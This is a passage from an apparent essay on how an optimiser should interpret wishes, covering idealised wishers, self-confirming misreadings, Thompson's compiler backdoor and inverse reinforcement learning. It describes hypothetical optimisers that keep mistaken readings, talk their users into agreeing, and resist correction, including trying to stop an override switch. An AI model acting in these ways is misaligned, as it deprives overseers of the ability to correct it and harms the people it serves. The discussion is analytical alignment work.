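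But the actual person's protest cannot always settle the matter. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that slavery had ended, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and considers giving one to a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The example is persuasive largely because his readers already share the later view of slavery, so it gives them less reason to trust a future whose values they cannot assess. He thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. He refuses to apply this rule to genies. A genie does not help Fred if it explains why his wish is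 deadly and then grants it because he is tired of the lecture.

Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strongest against giving the wisher complete information. The optimiser can work out that Fred would take box B without anyone having to live every possible life, and learning where the diamond is would not make Fred a different person. The objections apply when the optimiser can get an answer only by constructing a much wiser version of the wisher.

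### Why an improved self should count for more

David Enoch asked a more basic question: why idealise at all? You trust a person's reading of a clock more if the light is good and the clock works, because those conditions make the reading more likely to match the actual time, which does not depend on what anyone thinks. But if being valuable just means that an improved version of you would approve, the improved version's judgement has nothing independent to match. Enoch concluded that people who hold this view cannot use the obvious reason for preferring the improved version.

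In a second comment under Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, Salamon imagined meeting several alien species who all said that humans slightly misunderstood value and would revise their criteria in a few thousand years. She would then wonder whether her present criteria only approximated better ones, much as Galileo's and Newton's ways of judging physical theories seem to approximate later ones. If better criteria exist, that is a reason to idealise the wisher, since doing so is a way of finding them. But the right outcome would then depend on those criteria rather than on the wisher, so the optimiser could ignore the wisher if it had a better way of finding them.

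Fred's case gives a narrower reason that doesn't depend on the nature of value. He wants the diamond throughout, and the new fact only corrects his choice of means. Ruth has made no such mistake, so this reason doesn't show how the optimiser should idealise her. A practical answer goes a little further. People often ask for advice because they expect to regret uninformed choices, and a wisher can have that motive without any theory of value. That motive gives the optimiser a reason to consult some informed version that the wisher would respect, but not to treat any one version as final.

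### Choosing how to improve the wisher

Since the facts do not determine how to idealise someone, the optimiser might let the wisher choose. In Yudkowsky's proposal, people's wishes also govern how the system extrapolates them. But the actual Ruth may never have considered whether loyalty is a bias, or may be undecided. Letting her present view decide would also prevent that view from being corrected. For example, if a man wanted his idealised self never to hear evidence against his religion or politics, the optimiser would have to comply.

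The optimiser could ask how Ruth would want it to idealise her if she were wiser, but to find out it needs a method for making her wiser, which is what it was trying to choose. Adding a committee of wiser Ruths to check the method raises the same question about the committee. Requiring the improved person to endorse the method is not enough either, because a cult that teaches its members to regard their training as the only route to truth would easily pass that test. One commenter on the essay on wishes took the idea to its limit, proposing to get a genie that shares all your criteria by picking any genie and changing your criteria to match. The commenter said this might be most efficient if the genie killed you and returned an inanimate object.

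Limiting the optimiser to argument doesn't solve this. Another commenter observed that a genie forbidden to touch your brain except through your senses could still use powerful arguments that you do not really want your mother to live. Someone replied that an argument that convinced you with good reasons would be valuable even if you disliked the conclusion at first. That seems right, but the optimiser would then have to tell good reasons from effective pressure, and people who have just changed their minds are poor judges of which one persuaded them.

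Even so, nearly every reasonable way of informing Ruth might lead to the same verdict on most questions. That depends on facts about Ruth that the optimiser would have to investigate.

Could it avoid choosing a method by looking only at the wisher's dispositions, meaning how she would in fact respond in each situation? Kripke's argument against this approach, in his book on Wittgenstein, concerns addition. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, which Kripke called quus:

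x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Your past sums fit both plus and quus. The two functions give different answers for 68 + 57, which is 125 if you meant plus and 5 if you meant quus. You would answer 125, and a natural view is that this disposition makes it true that you meant plus.

Kripke replied that your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to answer sums that contain them. Your dispositions also include errors. Someone who often forgets to carry still means addition, but their answers fit equally well with another function that they calculate perfectly. One could instead ask what you would answer with unlimited memory and no mistakes, but nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would say. And an answer is a mistake only if it differs from the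 value of the function you meant, so this repair assumes the meaning that the dispositions were supposed to provide.

Two readings of a wish can differ as plus and quus do. Ruth's half weighting raises the same problem as forgetting to carry when adding. It may be a mistake in applying her values or one of those values, and her responses alone do not show which.

The argument may not be a special objection to the optimiser, because if it succeeds, it also applies to schoolchildren's sums and to a friend fetching coffee, both of which usually turn out well. An optimiser could also reject quus because plus is the simpler rule. It would be bringing this preference for simplicity to the wisher's behaviour, not finding it there, but the assumption is harmless here, since nobody wants to be understood as meaning quus. The preference is less useful where both candidates are natural, as with "she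 keeps her husband's last request" and "she keeps what remains of her daughter", which are about equally simple.

### The council for ants

Ruth could at least understand both facts. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, Conitzer considers a wisher who can't. The chapter is about AI systems as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Humans can't give an example of an option they can't conceive of, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and asks what would count as success by the ants' own concepts.

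He presents the possibilities as seven short memoirs by the humans. In the first, they build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but have never studied disease and can do nothing when one kills the ants. In the second, they breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the colonies, because they are built to seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters. Later memoirs add restrictions. In one, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they can steer an infected ant away from its colony but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another, the humans must never alter an ant hill. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to defend the hills, while the ants stay on Earth, although the ants might have liked to spread to other planets in slightly different hills.

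The seventh memoir applies the idea of an idealised wisher to ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Its members have competing theories about how to interpret the ants' behaviour and the little communication available. The Council has decided, with some dissent, that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaning, because an ant that could understand this option would have to be a different creature. He adds that if the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

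The fungus and spaceship cases differ, however. An ant cannot understand an antifungal but can understand a living colony, so the humans need a new concept only for the means. With the spaceship, no ant could have the goal itself. Fred's case resembles the fungus one. He can object to a world of paperclips without knowing what a paperclip is, because he knows much of what the paperclips would replace. A wisher with limited concepts therefore gives an optimiser more guidance about which disasters to prevent than about which new opportunities to take up.

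People may also be better placed than ants, since they can learn from one another and from a more capable teacher. Conitzer considers whether humans could, with enough help, understand everything significant, and is not confident that they could. He mentions quantum physics, which people have made little progress towards understanding intuitively in a century. That is some evidence of a limit, but a patient can decide whether to have an MRI scan without understanding the quantum physics behind it. The analogy with ants is strongest for options whose point, and not just their mechanism, humans cannot understand, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

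### When the versions disagree

A defender of idealisation can accept much of this and still find idealisation useful, because versions of a wisher who disagree about a great deal may agree on the case at hand. Every Fred who knows where the diamond is takes box B, and hardly any Fred wants the paperclips. An optimiser could act when the versions agree and treat disagreement as a reason to hold back, which would answer the question FAWS raises about disagreeing versions without choosing between them. In Ruth's case, it would put the manuscript in a drawer and tell her what it had found. Neither version of her would get what she wants at once, but either verdict could still be carried out later, which would not be true if the optimiser burned the manuscript.

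Holding back is less attractive when delay affects the outcome. If the wisher's mother is in a burning building and the versions disagree about which injuries are worth risking to get her out, an optimiser that doesn't act leaves her in the fire. It needs a default for such cases, but the versions may disagree about the default too.

The amount of disagreement also depends on which versions of the wisher the optimiser consults. If it models a hundred Ruths and tells all of them about the portrait first, they will all want to keep the manuscript. If it includes a version of Fred whom a cult has trained to worship paperclips, it will lose unanimity on a question that seemed settled. It can reduce the first problem by varying whatever looks arbitrary, such as the order of the lessons. To avoid the second, it must exclude some versions as corrupted, so it must still judge which changes to a person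 are improvements. But this demands less than finding the one correct method of idealisation, because the optimiser needs only a range of tolerable methods. Some doubt about the edges of that range is harmless when the verdict is the same throughout.

Yudkowsky came to doubt that such caution should be built in from the start. Within days of first writing the essay, he decided that his rules about how much agreement the system needs before it acts, including the lower threshold for "no" than for "yes", might belong in a pleasant future society rather than in the initial design. He worried that if every large change needed wide agreement, people might never manage to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He also accepted that extrapolation might have several possible end points, each the best by its own standard, and was content with any of them as long as the result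 was a good place to live. That attitude is reasonable when every version of the wisher could be happy with any of the end points, but each version of Ruth would see the other's choice as a betrayal.

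## How a misreading of the clause confirms itself

Pengvado's objection applies even if the wisher, unlike Ruth, has one clear view of how to interpret requests. The optimiser can still misread the clause and then use that misreading to check its own work.

In a comic example from his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky imagines working out what Fred wants by replacing him with a potted plant and decoding the waving of its leaves. He thinks Fred would object, and adds that he isn't saying so just because he imagines the leaves waving westward. A system that used this procedure would have to check for Fred's objection by decoding the leaves.

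### Four readings of the same clause

In an invented example, Tom's daughter is in hospital and sales calls keep waking him at night. He tells an optimiser never to let the phone wake him again, and adds the interpretive clause. He takes for granted that the hospital can still reach him.

The clause is itself a request, so whatever reading the optimiser starts with also assigns a goal to the clause: to grant Tom's wishes according to some reading. If the optimiser starts with reading r, let F(r) be the reading that the clause then demands. The starting reading is reflectively consistent when

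F(r) = r

An optimiser that uses such a reading to interpret the clause gets the same reading back. An r with this property is a fixed point of F. The table lists four possible readings, each with a made-up probability that the optimiser starts with it.

| Starting reading r | Probability | F(r) | Where the optimiser ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: what Tom meant | 0.5 | Intended | Intended |
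| Spoken: what Tom says without reflection | 0.2 | Spoken | Spoken |
| Persuaded: what Tom accepts after the optimiser has persuaded him | 0.1 | Persuaded | Persuaded |
| Delayed: what Tom says tomorrow | 0.2 | Intended | Intended |

Under the spoken reading, the optimiser blocks every call, including the hospital's. To check that it has understood the clause, it asks Tom how to interpret his instructions. He is busy and answers, "Just do as I say," which the optimiser takes as confirmation of its reading.

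Under the persuaded reading, the optimiser tells Tom that unbroken sleep will make him a better father, and he agrees to miss the hospital's calls. It then argues that it should keep interpreting his wishes this way, and he agrees to that too. It could have argued for a different reading, but the model assumes that it doesn't, because a standard that Tom can always be talked into accepting is easy to meet.

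The delayed reading is also a mistake, but a harmless one. The optimiser waits until morning and asks Tom, who has had time to think. He tells it to go by what he means, so it switches to the intended reading. The probability that it ends with the right reading is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the probability that it ends with a wrong one is 0.3.

Tom might try to improve these odds by repeating himself: "Interpret my wishes as I would, and interpret that instruction as I would, too." Each repetition applies F once more. After the first application, the probabilities are 0.7 for the intended reading, 0.2 for the spoken one and 0.1 for the persuaded one, and further applications don't change them. Repetition would help only if F took several applications to turn some mistaken reading into the intended one.

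The optimiser's report that its reading passed the check is also weak evidence that the reading is the intended one. Suppose Tom learns only that the optimiser examined its first reading and found nothing to change. That rules out the delayed reading, which the optimiser would have changed. The other three readings had a total probability of 0.8, so the probability that the optimiser started with the intended reading rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

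How often the optimiser starts with the right reading matters less than whether it later corrects its mistakes. An optimiser that starts with the intended reading 80% of the time and the spoken one 20% of the time ends up right 80% of the time. One that starts with the intended reading 30% of the time, the delayed one 60% and the spoken one 10% ends up right 90% of the time, because it corrects the delayed reading but not the spoken one.

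### Wishers who never settle

The model works only if the wisher's answers eventually settle on one reading, and Nora's never do. When the optimiser follows her words, she complains that it should have used its judgement, and when it uses its judgement, she complains that it should have followed her words. So F(words) = judgement and F(judgement) = words. Neither reading is reflectively consistent, and the optimiser's final choice depends on whether Nora has repeated the clause an odd or even number of times. This is an extreme case of what Yudkowsky calls muddle.

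If there are finitely many readings, the optimiser must eventually repeat one, so it ends either at a fixed point or in a cycle like Nora's. If there are infinitely many, it may do neither. For example, suppose that reading n is "what the wisher would say after n days' thought", and that the wisher always asks for one more day. Then F(n) = n + 1, and an optimiser that waits for a stable answer never acts.

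A designer could give Nora's case a fixed point by allowing mixtures. Let w be the share of requests on which the optimiser follows her words, and suppose that her complaints push it to 1 − w. Then w = 0.5 is a fixed point. (Some fixed point must exist whenever the new share varies continuously with the old one.) But Nora still complains about every request, whether or not the optimiser followed her words, so a reading can be stable without serving the wisher.

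The optimiser can at least notice Nora's cycle. It can report that her answers don't settle the question and wait, much as the system in the 2004 essay calls a programmer when there is too much muddle. Tom's optimiser gets a clean result from the spoken reading, so it has no reason to call anyone.

### Why an optimiser keeps a mistaken reading

An optimiser that finds no fault with its reading may also resist others' attempts to correct that reading. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* explains this with the example of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people. He judges the killings that would follow by his current values, not by those he would have after taking the pill. For the same reason, a sufficiently intelligent machine that maximises paperclips would refuse to have its goal changed.

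The same reasoning applies to readings. Suppose the spoken and intended readings call for the same action on 95 of Tom's next 100 requests. Tom's optimiser already has the spoken reading and uses it to judge whether to switch. By that standard, it will get all 100 requests right if it keeps the spoken reading and only 95 if it switches to the intended one, so switching looks like a loss. By the standard of the intended reading, the scores would be reversed.

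Arbital distinguishes trying to keep a preference from succeeding. An agent will try to keep its preferences if it chooses actions for their results and understands how its own design affects those results. To succeed, it must also know which changes to itself would preserve them, or be cautious enough not to change itself until it knows. A clumsy optimiser might therefore lose a mistaken reading by accident while trying to improve itself, but it might lose the intended reading in the same way, so clumsiness is not much of a safeguard.

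An AI that made itself more intelligent would probably overcome many other faults without anyone working on them specifically. Arbital's entry on reflectively consistent degrees of freedom gives the examples of trouble with General Relativity, losing to humans at poker and crashing on seeing a picture of a dolphin. But the AI would not correct a desire for paperclips instead of a good life for people, because it would not regard that desire as a fault.

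An optimiser that misunderstands gravity finds out when it acts, because its bridges fall down. A fallen bridge is a failure whether the optimiser wanted to carry traffic, please Tom or make paperclips, so it has a reason to study gravity whatever its goal. But an optimiser with the spoken reading can be right about everything that will happen. It may correctly predict that Tom will miss a call from the hospital and be distraught. Under that reading, neither outcome counts against the plan, because Tom said that the phone must never wake him.

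Some misunderstandings of a wisher are easier to correct. If Tom asks for silence from twelve o'clock, meaning midnight, and the optimiser thinks he means noon, his puzzled complaint at lunchtime should be enough to correct it, because the optimiser is trying to do what Tom meant and has a false belief about what that was. Pengvado's objection is weaker against an optimiser that treats its reading of the clause as a belief open to evidence than against one that adopts its first guess as a goal.

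A belief can survive any amount of evidence, however, if the optimiser misjudges what the evidence means. Suppose it thinks Tom is three times as likely to complain if the intended reading is right as he is if the spoken one is. Ten complaints then multiply the odds in favour of the intended reading by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If it thinks instead that Tom complains only when he is in a bad mood, and just as often under either reading, each complaint multiplies the odds by 1, so even ten thousand complaints change nothing. Arbital includes assumptions of this kind among the things that do not correct themselves, since an agent will want any copy of itself to start with the same probabilities it did, or with those probabilities updated on evidence. In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed, but thought it more promising to build a system that defers to human judgement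 about such assumptions than to get them right in advance.

### Stopping when nothing seems wrong

In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong identifies the same pattern in several other problems. One is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their own general moral principles and judgements about particular cases until these fit together and they feel no further urge to change anything. They start from their original intuitions in the hope that the result will be good, but the rule for stopping doesn't refer to those intuitions. As Armstrong puts it, "The morality judges itself", so someone who reaches the end knows only that the result is stable.

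Armstrong adds that errors tend to make such a process stop too early. His example is a person trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. This is difficult, but it becomes much easier if the person drops one of the two values. With the conflict gone, the person has little reason to reopen the question, so the lost value is unlikely to return.

Suppose, for illustration, that each round of revision carries a 2% chance of dropping an important value and settling there. The chance of avoiding this is about 82% over 10 rounds (0.98¹⁰) and about 36% over 50 (0.98⁵⁰). This gives some support to one of Armstrong's suggested remedies, not letting the process go too far from its starting point. But that can't be the whole answer, because an optimiser that never revised its reading would keep mistakes that one round of revision would have corrected, such as the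 delayed reading.

To prevent values from being lost, a commenter on the post proposed that resolving an inconsistency must never make a morality simpler. Armstrong had earlier made the similar suggestion that the result should be about as complex as human values. Another commenter replied with the example of someone who believes that people of different races should follow different moral rules. Replacing those rules with one set for everybody would make that person's morality simpler, and nearly everyone would call it an improvement. The proposed rule would therefore block some very good changes as well as bad ones.

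A value can also disappear without conflicting with any others. Another commenter gave the example of honouring one's ancestors, which Westerners have largely stopped doing although it fits well enough with their other values. It takes effort, and the ancestors do not demand it. The same commenter had hoped that someone who lost a value this way would notice that they now disagreed with their earlier values and go back. Someone replied that people are easy to seduce and trick, and that some AIs might be just as vulnerable to other tricks, so the difficulty is to define which changes are legitimate. Going back also requires a record of the earlier values, unaltered by the later ones.

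Yudkowsky had put a version of the interpretive clause into his own proposal seven years before DevilMaster. His description of humanity's extrapolated wishes ends with "interpreted as we wish that interpreted". He used this phrase to mean that the system could rewrite or replace its own procedure for working out what people want, and he called the rewriting renormalisation. The programmers would only have to build a satisfactory first version, which would work out which procedure people would prefer and then be replaced by it. People might even prefer something that did not extrapolate their wishes at all.

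In Tom's example, renormalisation replaces r with F(r), which works well for the delayed reading. Yudkowsky knew that it could not work from every starting point. He wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and the first version had to be good enough to answer very complex questions. He also thought that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different "self-consistent attractors". In the model, the intended and delayed readings both lead to the intended reading, while the spoken and persuaded readings each lead only to themselves.

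He suggested that the system might work out what humane philosophers would think of all the starting points and end points, to see whether one stood out as best. But an optimiser with the spoken reading would work this out from what the philosophers said without reflection. The optimiser could instead count how many starting points lead to each end point, which doesn't depend on its present reading. The count would favour the intended reading here, but only because the table has a row for what Tom says tomorrow. If the table also had rows for what Tom says when he is tired and when he is cross, the count might favour the spoken reading.

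A more modest lesson of the essay is to choose a starting point that is easy to leave. Yudkowsky worried that requiring wide agreement for every large change would make the starting point hard to leave. For a similar reason, he would not begin by giving each person a separate system to carry out that person's own wishes. No one person's wishes could change the rules between the systems, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. A collective system could still become an individual one later.

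He also thought his design had a built-in safeguard, because the system would change its rules if people would predictably scream at the result. The safeguard works if the system recognises a scream when it predicts one, but a potted plant would not scream at any result.

### Explaining the clause in more words

Tom might try to prevent the mistake by explaining, "By 'as I would interpret them', I mean what I have in mind, not what I blurt out." This would be enough for a friend. But an optimiser with the spoken reading has to interpret the phrase "what I have in mind". It does so by asking Tom what he has in mind and giving him no time to think, and he says, "No phone calls."

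The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about language in general. People ordinarily suppose that their words stand for things in the world. Putnam observes in *Realism and Reason* that this would help explain why using language helps them get what they want. But something has to connect each word with the right things. One answer is that words refer to whatever makes the speakers' whole theory of the world true. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) sets out what follows from that answer and why he rejects the conclusion.

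The answer works well on a small scale. In an example from Lewis, a detective says that Jack the Ripper is whoever did this, that and the other. If exactly one person did those things, the name refers to that person. This works because the other words in the sentence already have meanings. If all the words have to get their meanings at once, there are far too many ways to make the theory true.

An example in PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* reinterprets the word "cat" so that it applies to cherries. To see why nobody would notice, pair every cat with a cherry and everything else with itself, and write π(x) for the partner of x. Now let each name refer to the partner of its usual bearer, and each general word to the partners of the things it usually applies to. For any thing x and any class K,

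x is in K exactly when π(x) is in π(K)

"Tibbles is a cat" was true because Tibbles belonged to the class of cats. It is still true, because "Tibbles" now refers to the cherry paired with Tibbles, and "cat" refers to cherries paired with cats. If every other word changes in the same way, including words for relations such as "sits on", every sentence keeps its truth value.

The obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this is just more theory. The reply adds another sentence, and anyone who can reinterpret "cat" can reinterpret the word "cause" in that sentence to match. Lewis illustrates the move with a joke about a theorist who says "For I intended that there be no counterexamples" to dismiss a counterexample as a misunderstanding of his words.

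Lewis replies that requiring the sentence about causes to come out true is different from requiring the words to have the right causes. If causes fix reference, an interpretation on which "cat" means cherries is wrong, even if it makes every sentence about causes true. Lewis grants that a sceptic can keep asking what the words of this reply refer to, and that the person replying will never win the argument by these rules, but he says that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another".

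Applied to the clause, the reply suggests that longer instructions won't solve Tom's problem, because the optimiser has to interpret those words too. He needs an optimiser built so that its interpretations depend on what he meant. Explanations can still help, because most misunderstandings resemble the detective's case. If the optimiser misunderstands one word of the clause but understands the rest of the language, Tom can correct it. The spoken reading is harder to correct because it affects how the optimiser interprets everything Tom says, including the correction.

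Lewis also proposed a constraint on meaning that could rule out the cherries. Most classes of things are arbitrary, but a minority follow real similarities and differences in nature, and these are more eligible to be what a word means. For example, the class of green things is more eligible than the class of grue things, where "grue" means green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Eligibility comes in degrees, and the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between using eligible meanings and making what people say true. Lewis accepted that this balance is vague and leaves the meanings of some words slightly indeterminate.

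Eligibility probably doesn't favour the intended reading of the clause. Lewis, as a physicalist, measured it by how long a definition would have to be if it started from the basic properties of physics. The sounds that come out of Tom's mouth are probably easier to define that way than what he meant by them, which favours the spoken reading. But eligibility has to be balanced against fit with what Tom says, and that may favour the intended reading. He has spent his life saying things like "that isn't what I meant", and these remarks make little sense if he only ever means what he says on the spot. An optimiser that weighed all of them might get the clause right, but it would have to treat them as evidence about what he means in general, and the spoken reading gives it no reason to.

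Tom's problem is less severe than Putnam's in one respect. Putnam's swap of cats and cherries leaves every sentence as true as before, so no observation described in those sentences could reveal it. The spoken and intended readings, however, lead to different events, because the hospital can't reach Tom under the spoken one. Anybody who isn't using that reading can see that something has gone wrong.

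### A flaw that is not in the source code

Compilers give programmers an example of a false fixed point that they can inspect. A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into the instructions a machine runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, and use the existing version to compile the next. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a compiler can in this way pass on behaviour that appears nowhere in its source.

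He began with a harmless example. In the language C, programmers write \n for the start of a new line, and on most machines the compiler has to turn this into the number 10. The line of source code that does this amounts to "when you meet \n, produce \n", and doesn't contain the number 10. The compiler gets the number from the older compiler that translated it, which got it from an older one still, back to a version in which somebody wrote the number out. If that person had written 11, the same line would have passed on 11. Both numbers are fixed points, and nobody can tell from this line alone which one the compiler uses.

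Thompson then described a malicious use of the same mechanism. An attacker alters the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the program that checks users' passwords. The attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code and add both alterations to the new compiler, then deletes the alterations from the source. Someone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, and if they translate it again, they will use the altered compiler, which puts the alterations back. In Tom's case, these two checks correspond to rereading the clause and asking the optimiser to interpret it again.

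In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a way to detect the trick with an independent second compiler. The tester first uses the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. If the second compiler is free of the trick, the result is a working compiler without the alterations. Its instructions still differ from the suspect's, because two compilers rarely translate anything identically, so the tester uses this new compiler to translate the same source code again. An unaltered suspect compiler, made from that source code by its own earlier version, should match the final result bit for bit, while an altered one will differ.

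The second compiler may be slow or have faults of its own, as long as it translates this source correctly and does not contain the same trick. Wheeler's method also requires compilers that always give the same output for the same source. A match proves only that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. If someone left a flaw in the source itself, both compilers will reproduce it.

Tom could run a comparable test by giving the clause to a second, independently built optimiser and comparing what the two would do. If each has an independent 20% chance of starting with the spoken reading, both will start with it only 4% of the time. If they learned to interpret requests from the same material, the figure could be close to 20%, and Tom would learn very little from their agreement. He also has no equivalent of the bit-for-bit comparison. He can only try the two optimisers on particular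 requests, and two readings that agree on every request he tries may differ on the next.

### Evidence that does not pass through the reading

The second compiler works as a check because the suspect compiler takes no part in producing its result. Tom needs evidence about his wishes that is independent in the same way. When his daughter fell ill, he moved the phone to his bedside and turned up the ringer. His sister, who saw him do it, would know that he wanted the hospital to be able to reach him. The optimiser may have seen it too, but under the spoken reading only his words matter.

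Whoever checks the optimiser also has to know what to look for. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building such a system and fear they are making mistakes they cannot see. They ask what advice would keep an atheist American Jew from ruining the future of Islam with a system of his own, and plan to follow that advice themselves. One suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what he finds there. Others answer that he would never agree, and might misinterpret it if he did. Telling Tom's optimiser to find out what Tom really meant has the same problem, because it helps only if the optimiser already has the right idea of how to find out.

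Yudkowsky's own rule is that programmers should not rely on a system to check itself until they have verified that it checks significantly better than they do. They could test this by giving it, say, a hundred requests they know were misread, some obviously and some subtly, and counting how many misreadings it catches. If it misses every case in which someone took a hasty remark at face value, they will know it has adopted the spoken reading without having to ask the system about it. However, the test covers only mistakes that somebody thought to include.

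A check can also be much better at finding one false fixed point than another. Suppose that Tom's sister reviews the optimiser's plans, catches the spoken reading 90% of the time and the persuaded reading 20% of the time, and replaces any wrong reading she catches with the intended one. The probability of ending with a wrong reading falls from 0.3 to (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.1, but the persuaded reading's share of that probability rises from a third to four-fifths.

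The persuaded reading is harder to catch because it changes the person who would be asked to check it. If the sister asks Tom whether he really wants to miss the hospital's calls, he says yes and explains why, as sincerely as the people who defended faces they had not chosen. Something he wrote before the optimiser began talking to him would be better evidence of what he wants, and her check would be better still if the optimiser had no chance to persuade her as well. The same concern applies to the Last Judge of the 2004 essay, because a plain yes or no leaves the system little to misinterpret, but the system still prepares the picture that the judge sees.

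Finally, the evidence has to have some effect. If the sister's objection reaches the optimiser only as advice, the optimiser will interpret it as it interprets everything else, and may conclude that Tom never told it to listen to his sister. She could instead have a switch that lets the hospital's calls through regardless of what the optimiser concludes. The optimiser might still try to stop her from using it, because a ringing phone is a failure under the spoken reading.

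## Learning the wisher's reading from words and actions

When Tom moved the phone to his bedside, he gave anyone who saw him evidence that he wanted the hospital's calls. An optimiser can use such evidence if it does not commit itself to one reading at the start. It can list several readings, give each a probability, and adjust the probabilities as it watches and listens. The standard method is Bayes' rule:

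new probability of a reading ∝ old probability × probability of the evidence if that reading is right

The last factor comes from the optimiser's human model. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the idea to actions. It represents what a person wants as a reward function, which gives a score to each thing that can happen, and works backwards from the person's behaviour to the scores. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three human models that most of these methods use. The simplest assumes that people always take the best action. Boltzmann rationality assumes that they take better actions more often:

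probability of an action ∝ e^(β × value of the action)

A higher β means fewer mistakes. The remaining model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people seek reward but also keep their choices somewhat random.

Suppose that β is 1. Moving the phone is worth 2 points more to Tom than leaving it if he wants the hospital's calls, and 1 point less if he wants silence. He would then move it with probability 0.88 if he wants the calls and 0.27 if he wants silence. After seeing him move the phone, an optimiser that began with even odds would put the probability that he wants the calls at about 77%.

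### Confident in the wrong reading

The calculation is only as good as the optimiser's model of the human. George, who is eighty, finds his shopping heavy. Each week an optimiser offers to carry it, and he replies, "Don't trouble yourself." He would like the help but thinks it rude to accept. Under reading A, his reply is a request to be left alone. Under reading B, it is good manners, and the optimiser should carry the bags. The optimiser wrongly assumes that people who want to be left alone give this reply 60% of the time, and that people who want help give it 40% of the time.

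Each refusal therefore multiplies the odds for A by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. After twenty refusals the factor is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, so an optimiser that began with even odds now assigns a 99.97% probability to George wanting to be left alone. Each refusal makes George's optimiser more wrong, whereas Tom's, when it put his complaints down to bad moods, only left its estimate unchanged.

A careful optimiser might notice that something is wrong, because even if A were right, the chance of twenty refusals in a row would be only 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. Bayes' rule favours A only because the one alternative, B, fits even worse. But the optimiser gets this warning only because George refuses every time. If he refused twelve times out of twenty, his refusal rate would match A's prediction exactly, and the odds for A would still rise to 5 to 1. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*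 (2026) makes the general point that a model with a wrong assumption can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

### A game in which one player knows the goal

George could also help by making his wishes clearer. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) object that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning ignores this possibility, because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A better teacher would explain the steps, point out the spare coffee and let the learner try.

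"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game between a human and a robot, which plays the optimiser's part. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Each sees what the other does. The human therefore gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although the rules reward neither directly. The game also avoids the mistake of building a robot that watches someone who wants coffee and starts to want coffee itself.

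In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples.

| The human makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
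| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone acting alone would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that the human much prefers staples, since it can't tell a slight preference from a strong one. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.02 of immediate value but gains more than 4 later. This is the best strategy whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

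Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a person guiding a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot learned more when the simulated person chose routes partly to inform it than when the person simply took the best routes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made larger versions of the game practical to solve and no longer required the human to be fully rational. In its solutions too, the human teaches and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching.

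These solutions assume that the person and the robot have coordinated their strategies, but the 2016 paper concedes that nobody can program a person to follow one. People may try to teach the robot or may simply go about their own tasks, and the robot has to guess which they are doing.

### A stated goal as evidence

People also tell optimisers what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated goal as evidence about the intended one, much as an action is in the game. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function with only dirt and grass in mind. When the robot later comes to a field of lava, the function gives no sensible score for it, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive in.

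Their method assumes that Alice probably chose a goal that works well in the places she was thinking of:

probability of the stated goal ∝ e^(β × how well it serves the intended goal in those places)

Suppose three candidates for the intended goal give dirt and grass the same scores, but score lava at −100, 0 and +10. There was no lava in the places Alice had in mind, so her stated goal serves all three equally well there, and it gives a robot that began with no preference among them no reason to form one. The robot then plans for the worst case, in which lava scores −100, and goes round the lava.

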